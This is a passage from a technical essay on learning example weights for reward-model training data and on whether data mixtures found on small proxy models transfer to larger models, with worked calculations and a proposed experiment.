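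A model trained on casual votes could well be overconfident about math and code. Rescaling the unweighted model's scores, as suggested earlier for proxy models, would show how much of the gain comes from ranking responses better.

### Bots and synthetic labels

Driss and colleagues used Expert as the target and mixed the 10,000 bot pairs with 10,000 to 100,000 human pairs. Unweighted training performed worse when bots made up a large share of the data, and learned weights recovered the lost performance in almost every case. The weights of the bot pairs fell during the search, although the algorithm had no labels showing which pairs came from bots.

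The search also overfit on some of these pools. On the full human dataset, and on the mixtures of bot data with 60,000 and 100,000 human pairs, the loss on the target set kept falling after the test loss stopped improving. This isn't surprising when up to 155,577 weights are fit to 3,000 target pairs. Overfitting is also hard to detect on Expert, because an accuracy of 70% on 547 test pairs has a standard error of two percentage points.

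The experiment with synthetic labels used 45,000 pairs labeled by humans and 110,000 labeled by Gemini, again with Expert as the target. Without weights, the human pairs alone gave the best result. With learned weights, the Gemini pairs alone came much closer to the human ones, and the combination did best. The paper plots these losses but doesn't give the exact values. This could matter in practice because Gemini labels are cheap, but a developer might get some of the same benefit by giving the Gemini source a lower fixed weight, which Driss and colleagues did not test.

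### Dividing scarce pairs between training and target

A developer with a few thousand good STEM pairs could train on them directly or use them as the target set. Driss and colleagues tried both, along with a split that used 250 pairs as the target and added the rest to 33,000 human pairs for training. They tested each approach on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the 6,796 STEM pairs. The split gave the lowest test loss every time, even though it trained on 250 fewer STEM pairs than direct training.

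A single source weight might explain much of this. The STEM pairs left for training make up about 17% of the pool when all STEM pairs are available, and only about 4% when a quarter of them are. Unlike direct training, the search can raise these shares. A fairer baseline would train on the same pool with a few different STEM shares and choose among them using the 250 target pairs.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument for small target sets. It studies linear regression in which half of the training labels are wrong by an amount $\delta$, in a way that depends on an irrelevant feature. An idealized search picks the subset of training examples with the lowest target loss, and its error approaches zero as the training data grows. In one version, a model trained on all the data and then fine-tuned on $n'$ target examples keeps an error of at least

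$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\pi(1+n')^2}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, this lower bound is 0.006 for four target examples and about 0.0000025 for 250, so the guaranteed advantage is tiny unless the target set is very small.

In this theory, four target examples are enough to choose among any number of subsets, because only two coefficients affect the predictions. A reward model has many more ways to fit a target set by accident, as the overfitting on Expert showed. In the theory, the idealized search also does no better than ordinary training on all the data if all labels are correct and the target data resembles the training data.

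### Ranking language models as the target

The target can use a different loss from training. Arena uses a reward model in place of human votes to estimate how new language models would score on its leaderboard. Here, each language model's average score matters more than the loss on any single pair.

Driss and colleagues measured success by the Spearman correlation between two rankings of language models, one from the reward model's average scores and one from human votes. Ranks jump when two scores swap places, so they have no useful gradient. The search instead uses a smooth version:

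$$\tilde r_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the average score of language model $i$. With a small $\tau$, each better-scoring model adds almost 1 to the rank, and each worse one adds almost nothing. The table shows correlations for language models that the search did not use.

| Training loss | Target for the weights | Correlation, one split | Median of nine splits |
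| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | No weights | 0.541 | 0.83 |
| Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry | 0.565 | 0.88 |
| Bradley–Terry | Ranking | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Ranking | No weights | 0.325 | |

The two evaluations differ so much that only comparisons within a column are useful. In both, weights learned for ranking did best. Training directly on the ranking did worst, probably because a ranking of whole models contains little information about individual pairs. DreamPRM likewise benefited from its weights only when the outer loss matched how people would use the reward model.

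Doubling all scores does not change the correlation, so better calibration alone cannot explain these gains. Driss and colleagues learned the linear rule on 50,000 pairs and applied it to 92,000. It raised the correlation from 0.648 without weights to 0.915, almost as high as the 0.925 for individual weights.

### From 0.5B to 7B

For the transfer test, Driss and colleagues learned weights on the 0.5B model, using 45,000 human pairs and 5,000 STEM pairs for training, with STEM as the target. They then froze the weights and trained Qwen2.5 reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one epoch each, without computing metagradients. Both the individual weights and the linear rule lowered the STEM test loss at every size, compared with unweighted training.

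They then kept the linear rule and replaced the 45,000 human pairs with all 155,577. About 71% of these had not been used to fit the rule, but it again lowered the loss at every size. The paper plots both sets of results without printing the losses, so it is hard to say precisely whether the gain shrinks as models grow. It reports three seeds for comparing the two kinds of weights at 0.5B but doesn't say how many were used for the larger models.

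This success is somewhat surprising. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new metagradient ranking of the same blocks of training text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Changing the model size should disturb the ranking at least as much. But the linear rule can learn little except weak patterns that thousands of pairs share, such as slightly higher weights for coding prompts, and these patterns can help a larger model even if most of the variation between individual weights is noise.

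The search is practical at this scale. Ten passes with a 0.5B model take about 0.7 times the compute of one 7B pass, before counting the metagradients. If computing the metagradients made each pass take five times the compute, the search would take the equivalent of 3.6 full-size runs, compared with the 4.6 estimated earlier for 64 separate proxy runs. A developer can also reuse the linear rule on later data, which spreads the search's compute over several models.

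### What the transfer test leaves open

Driss and colleagues did not learn weights on any of the larger models. Their result shows that the 0.5B weights are better than none at 7B, but not that they are the best weights for a 7B model. With $J_7$ as the 7B model's test loss, the measured gain is

$$J_7(\mathbf{1}) - J_7(v_{0.5}) = \big[J_7(\mathbf{1}) - J_7(v_7)\big] - \big[J_7(v_{0.5}) - J_7(v_7)\big]$$

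where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for equal weights, $v_{0.5}$ for the weights learned at 0.5B and $v_7$ for weights learned at 7B. The first bracket is the gain available at 7B, and the second is the part lost by searching on the small model. A measured gain of 0.05 could mean that 0.05 was available and nothing was lost, or that 0.10 was available and half of it was lost. Learning weights at 1.5B and comparing them with the transferred ones would give a first estimate of the loss, for about three times the compute of the original search.

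Unweighted training is also a weak baseline. STEM is the target, but STEM pairs make up only a tenth of the 50,000-pair pool, so almost any engineer would give them more weight. In the Thomson project, the mixture that did best on the small model would have done worse on the full-size model than one set by hand. The transfer test has no hand-set mixture, so it could not have revealed this problem.

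All four models are from the Qwen2.5 family and were probably pretrained on similar data. The weights may transfer less well to a model from another developer, whose pretraining could already have covered what the small Qwen model had to learn from the STEM pairs. The test also measures only loss, so differences in calibration could account for part of the gain at every size.

### Turning example weights into a mixture

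Example weights imply a mixture. If source $i$ has $n_i$ pairs with an average weight of $\bar v_i$, its share of the total weight is

$$w_i = \frac{n_i \bar v_i}{\sum_j n_j \bar v_j}.$$

The paper plots the distribution of weights in the bot experiments as curves, and the weights of bot pairs move below those of human pairs. It doesn't report the averages, so the table uses invented ones to show the calculation for 30,000 human and 10,000 bot pairs.

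| Source | Pairs | Pooled share | Average weight | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 30,000 | 75% | 1.1 | 89% |
| Bot | 10,000 | 25% | 0.4 | 11% |

Averaging the weights within a source discards the differences between its pairs. If half the pairs have a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 2, the average is 1, as if the search had changed nothing. Averaging would erase the entire drop in STEM loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572, because all the training pairs came from the human dataset, which would make up 100% of the mixture both before and after the search. Keeping any of that gain would require dividing the dataset into topics such as coding, math and casual chat before averaging.

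Calian and colleagues similarly calculated how the shares of the Pile's domains change as DataRater drops more text. They got worse results from learning weights for whole domains directly than from filtering individual passages. In a version that adapts during training, they found that the best shares depended on how far training had progressed, which a single average would not show either.

A source's average metagradient score can also understate how much the source matters. Among the arithmetic data in Lee and colleagues' study, worked examples had an average score near zero because many were helpful and many were harmful at a given moment. Yet when the researchers removed all of them, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. Metagradients describe the effects of small changes, so they may not predict the effect of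 removing a whole source. Driss and colleagues' search changes the weights in many small steps, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

A direct test would be to replace each pair's weight with the average for its source or topic and retrain the larger models. If most of the gain remained, a developer could use an ordinary mixture instead of individual weights. Driss and colleagues already have the weights, so the test would take one extra training run per model size.

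## Whether weights found on small models hold on larger ones

The weights that Driss and colleagues learned on a 0.5B reward model beat equal weights on models of up to 7B. It is tempting to sum this up by saying that the weights transfer, but the word can mean three things:

- **Rank invariance:** mixtures keep the same order of merit when the model or the dataset grows.
- **Stable optimum:** the best mixture stays the same.
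- **Useful transfer:** the mixture that won on the small model beats some default on the large one.

If mixtures rank in the same order on small and large models (rank invariance), the best mixture is also the same on both (a stable optimum). The weights found on the small model then beat the default on the large one, which makes the transfer useful, unless the default was already the best mixture. However, a transfer can be useful without a stable optimum, and an optimum can be stable without rank invariance, as these invented reward model losses show.

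| Share of coding pairs | Loss at 0.5B | Loss at 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (default) | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.570 | 0.460 |
| 20% | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 30% | 0.540 | 0.470 |

The small model does best with 30% coding pairs and the 7B model with 20%, and the 30% mixture ranks third on the 7B model. Copying the 30% mixture from the small model still beats the default by 0.03, which is 60% of the 0.05 gain that a search at 7B would have produced.

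A developer mostly needs useful transfer and some idea of how much of the gain is lost. But useful transfer is easy to show against a weak default, as Driss and colleagues did. Pretraining researchers have tested the stronger claims about transfer more often.

### Pretraining results that support transfer

*Domain2Vec* (Zhang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on mixtures of two text collections and measured their losses on 20 validation sets. The rankings of the mixtures at the two sizes had a Spearman correlation of 0.974.

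A rank correlation of 0.974 is close to perfect, but it comes from only six mixtures, spaced 20 percentage points apart. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of six lowers the correlation to 0.943. If 0.974 is an average over validation sets, the rankings at the two model sizes typically differed by one such swap or none. The test can't detect a shift in the optimum that is smaller than the spacing.

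RegMix's correlation of 0.97 came from 64 mixtures, which is a harder test. But a high correlation over many mixtures is weak evidence that the best few are ranked correctly. If two rankings of 64 mixtures agree except that the top ten are in reverse order, their correlation is still 0.992.

In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixture weights transfer usefully in midtraining, which, like reward modeling, starts from a pretrained model. They trained separate expert models on math, code, instruction data and web text, then averaged the experts' parameters in different proportions. They used the proportions that scored best on benchmarks as the data mixture. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture averaged 58.4, compared with 57.9 for weights set by hand and 54.2 for natural shares.

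They then used the same mixture to train a 16-billion-parameter model, and it again beat the hand-set weights. Those weights were a demanding baseline, because the company's data team had tuned them through extensive trials and used them for an earlier flagship model. But nobody ran a search at 16B, so a different mixture could be optimal at that size. The increase in scale is also smaller than the total parameter count suggests, because both models activate only 1.4 billion parameters for each token.

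MergeMix offers some evidence that the best mixture stays stable during training. Repeating the search halfway through a training run gave almost the same mixture.

### Pretraining results in which the best mixture moves

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, derived how the best mixture changes with the amount of data. They assume that source $i$ contributes $\beta_i N_i^{-\gamma_i}$ to the validation loss, where $N_i$ is its number of tokens and $\gamma_i$ sets how quickly its benefit runs out. At the best allocation, one more token must lower the loss equally in every source:

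$$\beta_i \gamma_i N_i^{-(\gamma_i+1)} = \mu \quad \text{for all } i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_i = \left(\frac{\beta_i\gamma_i}{\mu}\right)^{1/(\gamma_i+1)}$$

A larger budget means a smaller $\mu$, so the sources with small exponents grow fastest. Suppose two sources have exponents of 0.5 and 0.2 and start with equal shares. The first source's best share falls from 50% to 38% with ten times the data, and to 27% with a hundred times. The best mixture stays the same only if all the exponents are equal.

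In Kang and colleagues' experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers had large shares at small budgets, while the share of broad web text grew at larger ones. They also searched for the best weights at two training lengths and tried both sets of weights at each length. The table shows perplexity for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

| Weights | Trained on 0.3B tokens | Trained on 1.2B tokens |
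| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Found at 0.3B tokens | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Found at 1.2B tokens | 46.31 | 26.97 |

This is a real case of the pattern in the invented table. Each set of weights scores best at the run length used to find it, so the ranking flips. But the weights from the short runs still improve the longer run by 1.02 points, or 89% of the 1.14-point gain from searching at the full length. The flip is uncertain, because the two searched mixtures differ by less than half a percent at either length and the table gives no measure of noise.

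Kang and colleagues extrapolated from their short searches to a run of 3 billion tokens. The resulting mixture reached a perplexity of 21.12, compared with 21.68 for the best competing method. The comparison omits their own mixture without the extrapolation, so it is unclear how much the extrapolation adds. Within each comparison, their AutoScale experiments vary the amount of data but not the model size.

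*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* covers both. In its theory, the loss on source $i$ is approximately

$$L_i(w) = c_i\, x_i(w,N)^{-b_i} + A_i (D w_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

where $N$ is the model size, $D$ the amount of data and $x_i$ the part of the model's capacity that goes to source $i$. The remaining letters are constants. The first term reflects competition between sources for limited capacity. The second is noise from having seen too few examples of a source.

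If model capacity were the only limit, the best training mixture would match the mixture of the target data. Noise from limited data shifts weight toward sources that are harder to learn. More parameters reduce the effect of limited capacity and more data reduces the effect of noise, so the best mixture generally depends on both model size and the amount of data.

The formula, fitted to models with 200 million parameters, predicted the best mixture for models with 700 million parameters and twice the data. At that larger scale, this mixture had a lower loss than the one the formula gave for the small scale. The same was true when going from 122 million to 1 billion parameters with three times the data. Both tests increased model size and data together, so it is unclear which of them changed the best mixture.

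In the second test, the extrapolated mixture only tied with one from Shukor and colleagues' additive law, which assumes that the best mixture is the same at every scale. That law had an advantage because it was fitted to runs at the larger scale. Searching close to the final scale may therefore work as well as modeling how the best mixture changes with scale.

### What reverses in ByDoRe

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that rankings of domains by loss reverse with ten times the data. In one case, Enron emails had a lower loss than GitHub code until about 0.95 billion tokens, and a higher loss after that. The paper describes this as a violation of rank invariance, but RegMix assumes that *mixtures* keep their order, and one mixture could beat another at every scale even if the two domains trade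 places.

ByDoRe learns a probability distribution over mixtures on a one-million-parameter proxy model. The paper that introduces it reports benchmark scores for one-billion-parameter models trained on 150 billion tokens with weights from several methods.

| Sources | Human weights | RegMix | AutoScale | ByDoRe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 domains of the Pile | 45.75 | 48.22 | 46.15 | 48.50 |
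| GitHub and Enron emails | 37.72 | 33.15 | 35.45 | 38.35 |

With 17 domains, RegMix's weights transferred usefully from one million parameters to one billion. With only two domains, GitHub and Enron emails, they did 4.6 points worse than weights chosen by people. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to unstable rankings and loss curves that do not follow a scaling law. But ByDoRe's weights also come from a one-million-parameter proxy and stay fixed at the larger scale, so its success depends on transfer too. A small proxy can evidently be good enough here if the search uses it differently.

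Repetition is another plausible cause. The Enron collection has 1.76 GiB of text, perhaps half a billion tokens. If it makes up 10% of a 150-billion-token run, the model trains on it about 30 times. At the same weight, a RegMix proxy trained on one billion tokens would cover a fifth of the collection, so its results could not reflect any harm from repetition.

### Repetition mismatch

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly by mixing WikiText, a collection of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, with enough web text that none of it was repeated. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or about five passes over it.

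In a run one sixteenth as long as the full one, the best mixture was WikiText alone. Even at 100%, the short run went through WikiText only twice, too few times for repetition to do harm. Using this mixture in the full run would have made WikiText's share 85 percentage points too high.

The remedy is to shrink the sources along with the run. Zhou and colleagues kept a sixteenth of each source, so that a given share of the mixture meant the same number of passes over that source as in the full run. The error then fell to 10 points, and the smaller run still used only about 6% of the full run's tokens.

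This corrects for the length of the run but not for the size of the model. At full length, the best share of WikiText depended heavily on model size:

| Model size | Best WikiText share | Passes over WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30M | 75% | 24 |
| 124M | 35% | 11 |
| 757M | 15% | 5 |
| 1.17B | 15% | 5 |

Using a 30M proxy would give the largest model five times too much WikiText, even with a full-length run. The optimum hardly moves between 757M and 1.17B, which is encouraging for proxies that are not too small. Shrinking the sources also raised the error at 30M from 25 to 55 points, because the smallest model needs many different examples and the smaller source no longer had enough of them.

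### The same problem with 5,000 preference pairs

Suppose a source has 5,000 preference pairs, the full run makes 115,000 draws, and the full-size reward model does best with three passes over the source. The source's best share is then $3 \times 5{,}000 / 115{,}000$, or 13%. A trial run with a sixteenth of the draws makes 7,188, and the table compares two ways of setting it up.

| Run | Draws | Pairs kept from the source | Passes at 13% | Passes at 33% |
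| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full run | 115,000 | 5,000 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Short run, whole source | 7,188 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Short run, reduced source | 7,188 | 312 | 3.0 | 7.7 |

When the short run draws from the whole source, it uses fewer than half of the pairs even at a weight of 33%, and at 100% it would make only 1.4 passes over them. If the pairs are good, the search will keep raising the weight, because nothing in the short run shows where to stop.

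With 312 pairs, the number of passes is right if the other sources shrink by the same factor. But 312 pairs may be too few to teach a reward model much about math or safety, and the choice of pairs would add noise to the results. A quarter-length run would keep 1,250 pairs, which seems a safer compromise.

Giving the proxy all 115,000 draws, as in the design suggested earlier, avoids discarding pairs. But repetition may still harm a small reward model less than a large one, as it did with language models. If the small model did best with five passes over the scarcest source instead of three, the search would choose a share of 22% instead of 13%. Nobody seems to have measured this for reward models, so it is sensible to try two or three weights for that source on the full-size model.

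### Learning rates

A proxy can also rank mixtures wrongly because its learning rate suits some of them better than others. Developers usually train every proxy with the same settings, but they later tune the full-size model for the data it receives. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a web dataset on a 125-million-parameter model. The version with stricter removal of duplicates performed worse than the other at one common learning rate but better at a slightly higher one.

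A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, the target loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta J \approx -\eta\, \nabla J \cdot \nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L^\top H\, \nabla L$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the target loss. The first term measures how well the data points toward the target, and the second how much a large step overshoots. Suppose mixture A has a dot product of 1.0 and a curvature term $\nabla L^\top H \nabla L$ of 8, while mixture B has 0.8 and 5.5.

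| Learning rate | Change with A | Change with B | Better mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0077 | A |
| 0.2 | −0.040 | −0.050 | B |

Mixture A has more useful data but looks worse at the higher rate because of overshooting. When each mixture gets its own best rate (0.125 for A and about 0.145 for B), A is ahead again, with a change of −0.0625 compared with −0.0582 for B.

The researchers address this problem by training proxies with a very low learning rate. They tested this on 23 pretraining datasets, including ten with different domain mixtures, and tuned the full-size models separately for each dataset. With standard learning rates, the dataset rankings from three kinds of proxy with 70 to 125 million parameters correlated below 0.75 with the ranking from GPT-2 Large. With rates below 0.0001, all three correlations rose above 0.92. The researchers recommend a rate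 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

These experiments used each training example only once, and lowering the learning rate may not work as well for preference data. Reward model training usually has a low learning rate already, and it has to fit a new output layer in a few hundred steps. Lowering the rate by another factor of 10 could leave the model's accuracy close to chance. It would also slow memorization, which would hide the harm from repetition that a trial run is meant to detect. For reward models, I expect it would work better to train a few mixtures at two or three learning rates and check whether their ranking changes.

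### Skills that appear only in larger reward models

There is less evidence on preference data. In the Thomson project, the best mixture on the small model would have done worse on the full-size model than hand-set weights, so transfer can be useful and still sometimes fail. But Anthropic's curves of performance against data ratio were flatter for larger reward models, so choosing the wrong ratio hurts them less.

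*WorldPM* (2025) did not vary mixtures, but it shows how differently the parts of a reward model's ability can scale. Its developers trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. They grouped their tests into three kinds:

| Kind of test | What it measures | Effect of scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | Spotting responses that are deceptively appealing | Steady improvement |
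| Objective | Recognizing correct answers | Improvement only in larger models |
| Subjective | Matching the tastes of particular people or AI judges | No clear trend |

This suggests that a small proxy could lead a search to the wrong weights, though WorldPM did not test this. Suppose a 7B model can learn to recognize correct solutions from a source of checked math answers, but a 0.5B model cannot. Adding math pairs would then bring the proxy no benefit and leave fewer draws for other sources. The search would push the math source's weight toward its minimum, even if the full-size model would have gained several points from it.

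A search on a small proxy model could give subjective sources too much weight. If a small model learns a group's tastes about as well as a large one does, these sources will look valuable on the proxy relative to math pairs, which have little effect on a model that size.

Even so, Driss and colleagues' 0.5B model did improve on STEM pairs, and the weights it produced also helped larger models. A small model might learn more from pairs with checked answers than from forum votes, which teach correctness only indirectly. A developer can check each source by training the proxy on it alone and testing on held-out pairs. If the proxy's accuracy stays near 50% while a larger model does clearly better, the proxy is a poor guide to that source's weight.

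### Splitting a budget between fine-tuning and preference data

In their 2026 study of annotation budgets, Wang, Verma and colleagues use small models to choose the split for larger ones. As noted earlier, more than half of the range of ratios came within 10% of the best score on most tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a ratio.

A wide plateau also makes transfer easy to achieve. If the good ratios form one unbroken stretch that covers more than half of the range, that stretch includes the midpoint, so an equal split would come within 10% of the best score without any search. This holds at every model size where the plateau is this wide. A transferred ratio that meets the same standard is therefore weak evidence that the optimum stayed in place. The study also divides data between two stages of training, whereas a reward model's mixture divides data among sources within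 one stage.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the three claims together for reward models by training on the same mixtures at several model sizes. A reasonable version would use models from one family, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and three data sources, one of them with only 5,000 pairs. At each size, the researchers would train on 20 mixtures, with three random seeds for each. The 20 should include equal shares, pooled shares and a mixture that an experienced engineer sets by hand.

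Every run should have the same number of draws, and the learning rate should be tuned at each model size. The target set needs several thousand pairs, and results should be reported separately for objective, adversarial and subjective judgments.

The researchers would then fit a curve to the results at each size and find its best mixture, which amounts to a separate search at every size. Finally, they would train all four winning mixtures at all four sizes with new seeds. With $w_s$ as the mixture found at size $s$ and $J_t$ as the target loss at size $t$, the cost of searching on the wrong size is

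$$R(s \to t) = J_t(w_s) - J_t(w_t).$$

This is the quantity missing from Driss and colleagues' experiment.

Tests of whether mixtures rank the same across model sizes need to account for variation between seeds. If the rankings of the 20 mixtures from two seeds at 7B have a correlation of only 0.8, then a correlation of 0.8 between 0.5B and 7B is no evidence that size affects the ranking. Similarly, a different optimum at each size may not be an effect of size, because the optimum can appear to move between seeds when performance varies little with the weights.

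If compute is proportional to model size, the 240 initial runs take as much compute as 103 runs at 7B, and the 48 final runs add the equivalent of about 21 more. *A Long Way to Go* reports two GPU hours per 10,000 pairs. At that rate, the whole experiment would take roughly 2,800 GPU hours, and repeating it with a second model family would double that.

If $R(0.5\text{B} \to 7\text{B})$ were within the noise and the hand-set mixture did clearly worse, developers could safely search at 0.5B for sources like these. If $R(0.5\text{B} \to 7\text{B})$ were large but $R(3\text{B} \to 7\text{B})$ were small, they would need a proxy closer to the final size, which would save much less compute.
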